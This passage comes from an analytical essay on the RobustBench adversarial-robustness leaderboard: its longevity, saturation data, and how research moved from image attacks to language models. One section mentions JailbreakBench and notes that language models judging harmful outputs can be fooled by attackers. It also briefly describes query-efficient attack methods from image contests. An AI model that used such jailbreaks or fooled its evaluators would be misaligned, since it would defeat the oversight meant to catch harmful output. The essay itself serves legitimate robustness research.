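The early models may also have attracted later ones. A designer who entered in 2021 could see how a new method compared with dozens of published ones, whereas an early entrant to the warm-up could compare a method with only a few baselines. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that early attention and citations affect whether people later adopt a benchmark, much as early sharing helps a post spread on social media. This is plausible, but the analogy doesn't measure the effect. Seeding also can't directly explain the 45 models from 24 outside papers that were added after the first copy.

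The quality of the test probably mattered as well, because designers learn little from a test weaker than the one in their own paper. A competing leaderboard used RayS, an attack that relies only on the label a model returns. Croce and colleagues report that scores on that leaderboard tended to exceed even the designers' own estimates of their models' robustness. They found the same problem in a few results from an earlier benchmark by Dong and others, which also omitted some of the best defences.

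Croce and colleagues were judging their competitors, so their criticism needs some independent support. AutoAttack's record provides it, since the test lowered nearly all the published scores that Croce and Hein checked. A leaderboard that opened a year earlier would have had to use weaker attacks or rely on individual evaluations, as Robust ML did. But we cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the people behind it, because AutoAttack's developers also helped launch RobustBench three months later.

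The site also needed upkeep, which Croce and colleagues planned for from the beginning. Their paper has a maintenance plan that covers hosting, storage and computing. Several people shared the work, as the paper's eight authors came from three universities and four of them contributed equally as lead authors. Organisers' decisions limited the other open tests. Madry and colleagues stopped accepting attacks on the MNIST network in May 2022, and the organisers of the unrestricted contest never launched its main phase.

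A lapse in maintenance could also explain why RobustBench stopped growing, since the organisers last changed the repository in March 2025 and added no models after that. But these dates don't show whether the organisers stopped because nobody was sending them models, or researchers stopped sending models because the site looked inactive.

### How unusual RobustBench's long run is

RobustBench's run looks less mysterious when compared with other benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public database. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, and the share for computer vision alone was 52%. It is therefore quite normal for a test like the warm-up to receive a couple of entries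 and then no more.

Use was also very uneven. Among vision datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 21% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. If a few benchmarks attract most of the research, there will always be one that lasted, and in hindsight its features may seem more important than they were. RobustBench is better known than the warm-up because people kept using it, so anyone comparing the two already knows which one lasted.

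The database was incomplete, so a lack of later results there does not prove that people stopped using a benchmark. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for language models, notes that nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks researchers use, so it relies on citations and on GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. RobustBench's entries are a third measure of use, but they miss researchers who run AutoAttack or download a model without submitting anything.

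Ott and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks emphasise versatility, breadth and real-world utility. RobustBench's main table is weak on the last two because it tests models on small images against one idealised kind of attack. Its success suggests that a narrow benchmark can last if it matches what researchers in one field are already doing.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the features that help a benchmark remain useful. By their index, 29 of their 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the top models well. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant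 on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the index, which falls when a larger test set reduces the standard error. Size still matters in practice for RobustBench, because a two-point gap between models is informative with 10,000 images but could easily be chance with 500.

Growth of the whole field was probably necessary for RobustBench's long run, but the choice of a common task determined how much of that growth reached it. In 2021 Croce and colleagues cited a list, kept by Carlini, of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, over 40 times as many as the main table has ever included. That growth would have helped every test open at the time, however, and the 18 papers from 2019 show that an open leaderboard could miss nearly all of that year's work.

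### The move to language models

RobustBench's main table has no model from a paper dated after 2024. Ott and colleagues give three reasons a record may stop rising: the benchmark has reached its ceiling, researchers can't find better methods, or they have lost interest. The first is unlikely here because the record is still below the predicted ceiling of about 90%.

Researchers in the field say that interest has moved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that "adversarial ML research has shifted towards studying larger, general-purpose language models", and the 2026 conference version keeps that statement. Their account is informed, since two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, spent years breaking image defences. It does not measure the change, however, because they give no count of papers, and they regret some of the consequences.

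The later work of RobustBench's organisers supports the same conclusion. Rando and colleagues cite JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a language model past its safeguards. Five of RobustBench's eight authors, including all four lead authors, also co-wrote JailbreakBench (Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag, Debenedetti and Flammarion). The people best placed to maintain the image leaderboard had thus begun work on a similar one for language models in 2024, the year the last papers on RobustBench's main table appeared.

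The rising cost of setting a record is a serious alternative explanation, but loss of interest better explains why no new models arrived at all. The current leader probably took more computation than most university groups can afford, which would explain the lack of new leaders. But most entrants had never held the record, and small networks, faster training methods and compressed models, which had been listed before, were still affordable. Cost may have contributed to the loss of interest.

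Work on adversarial images has continued on a smaller or at least less visible scale. The attack by Yu, Feng and colleagues on a defence with "dummy" outputs dates from 2026, as do several papers on transfer attacks that still use the 2017 competition images. Some researchers may be training new robust networks without submitting them to RobustBench. A new method could also restart progress in the table. In Ott and colleagues' data, 241 of 1,079 record histories had a long flat period followed by a sharp rise.

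Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and the reasons help explain why RobustBench worked. With images, an evaluator can limit the change to each pixel, count wrong labels and use gradients to search for the worst case. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers on language models face no such limit, since any text might cause harmful output. Deciding whether an output is harmful takes judgement, and evaluators often leave this to another language model, which attackers may also be able to fool. According to the paper, people writing attacks by hand still beat automatic methods, so a fixed program would overrate many defences. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat. RobustBench avoided all four problems because it covered a narrow question and required fixed weights.

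### Many entries and useful results

A steady flow of entries does not prove steady progress. Most of the recent rise in RobustBench's top score came from scale and better synthetic images. A single benchmark could also steer a field's research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) summarises earlier work which argued that a dominant benchmark favours methods suited to its peculiarities, while a choice of benchmarks lets researchers report only those on which their models do well. RobustBench may have the first problem, because WideResNets lead on CIFAR-10's small images but do much worse than other networks on ImageNet.

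An entry can be useful without setting a record. Four of the 98 models keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and anyone planning to build on those methods can learn this quickly. The corrections to MeanSparse and the neural-ODE model saved other researchers from copying improvements that did not exist.

A large collection also makes new kinds of study possible. Croce and colleagues used the downloadable models to examine calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The gap between the two averaged 21 percentage points for the robust CIFAR-10 models, reaching 70 for one of them, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were underconfident, and a simple rescaling of the outputs removed much of the difference. Testing only one or two networks could not have shown whether the poor calibration was a general effect of adversarial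 training or a quirk of one design.

Croce and colleagues also tested how attacks transfer between models. Adversarial examples built on one robust network often fooled other robust networks but rarely fooled ordinary ones. Examples built on ordinary networks fooled both kinds. Their 2021 paper cited 16 other works that had referred to the leaderboard or used its models, including four that tested new attacks on those models. These citations are a better sign of the leaderboard's usefulness than its number of entries, though the organisers chose which works to cite.

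Rando and colleagues defend narrow problems like this one because a clear definition lets researchers recognize failure, compare methods and build on earlier results. They accept that a decade of work has largely failed to solve robustness to small pixel changes, but they doubt that a field which can't make progress on this problem will do better on vaguer ones. They also report the opposing view, that limits on pixel changes were always a toy version of security and that researchers have now moved on to real threats. RobustBench exposed many false claims, which supports Rando and colleagues' argument about measurement, but it gives less support to the hope that good measurement will lead to a solution.

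Short contests mostly produced new attacks, and some did so quickly. In the fifteen-week *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, for example, the team that came second in the non-targeted track used an attack that made each query more effective. It searched a grid of 300 values instead of the image's full 12,288, enlarged the result to cover the middle of the picture, and kept track of which values had helped so that later guesses would favour them.

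The team JeromeR used a method called Decoupled Direction and Norm both in its winning attack and to train its defence. The method searches for the smallest change to an image that fools a network, adjusting the direction of the change separately from its size. The contest probably gave the teams a reason to finish and test their ideas by a set date, although some of the methods might have appeared without it. TRADES, which won the defence track, also had a separate paper, so its later influence can't be credited to the contest alone.

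Entry counts don't show this difference in what the formats produced. A contest with a deadline can reward an ingenious attack on the models available at the time, but its ranking may be of little interest a year later. A standing table accumulates models and shows which claims held up under a common test, though most entries don't change the top ranks. The two formats also drew on each other. Croce and colleagues referred to the trivial defence from the warm-up when they explained RobustBench's entry conditions. Square Attack led the MNIST table two months before AutoAttack included it. Jérôme Rony, one of the two members of JeromeR, later worked on another attack that he and his co-authors tested on networks from RobustBench's collection.
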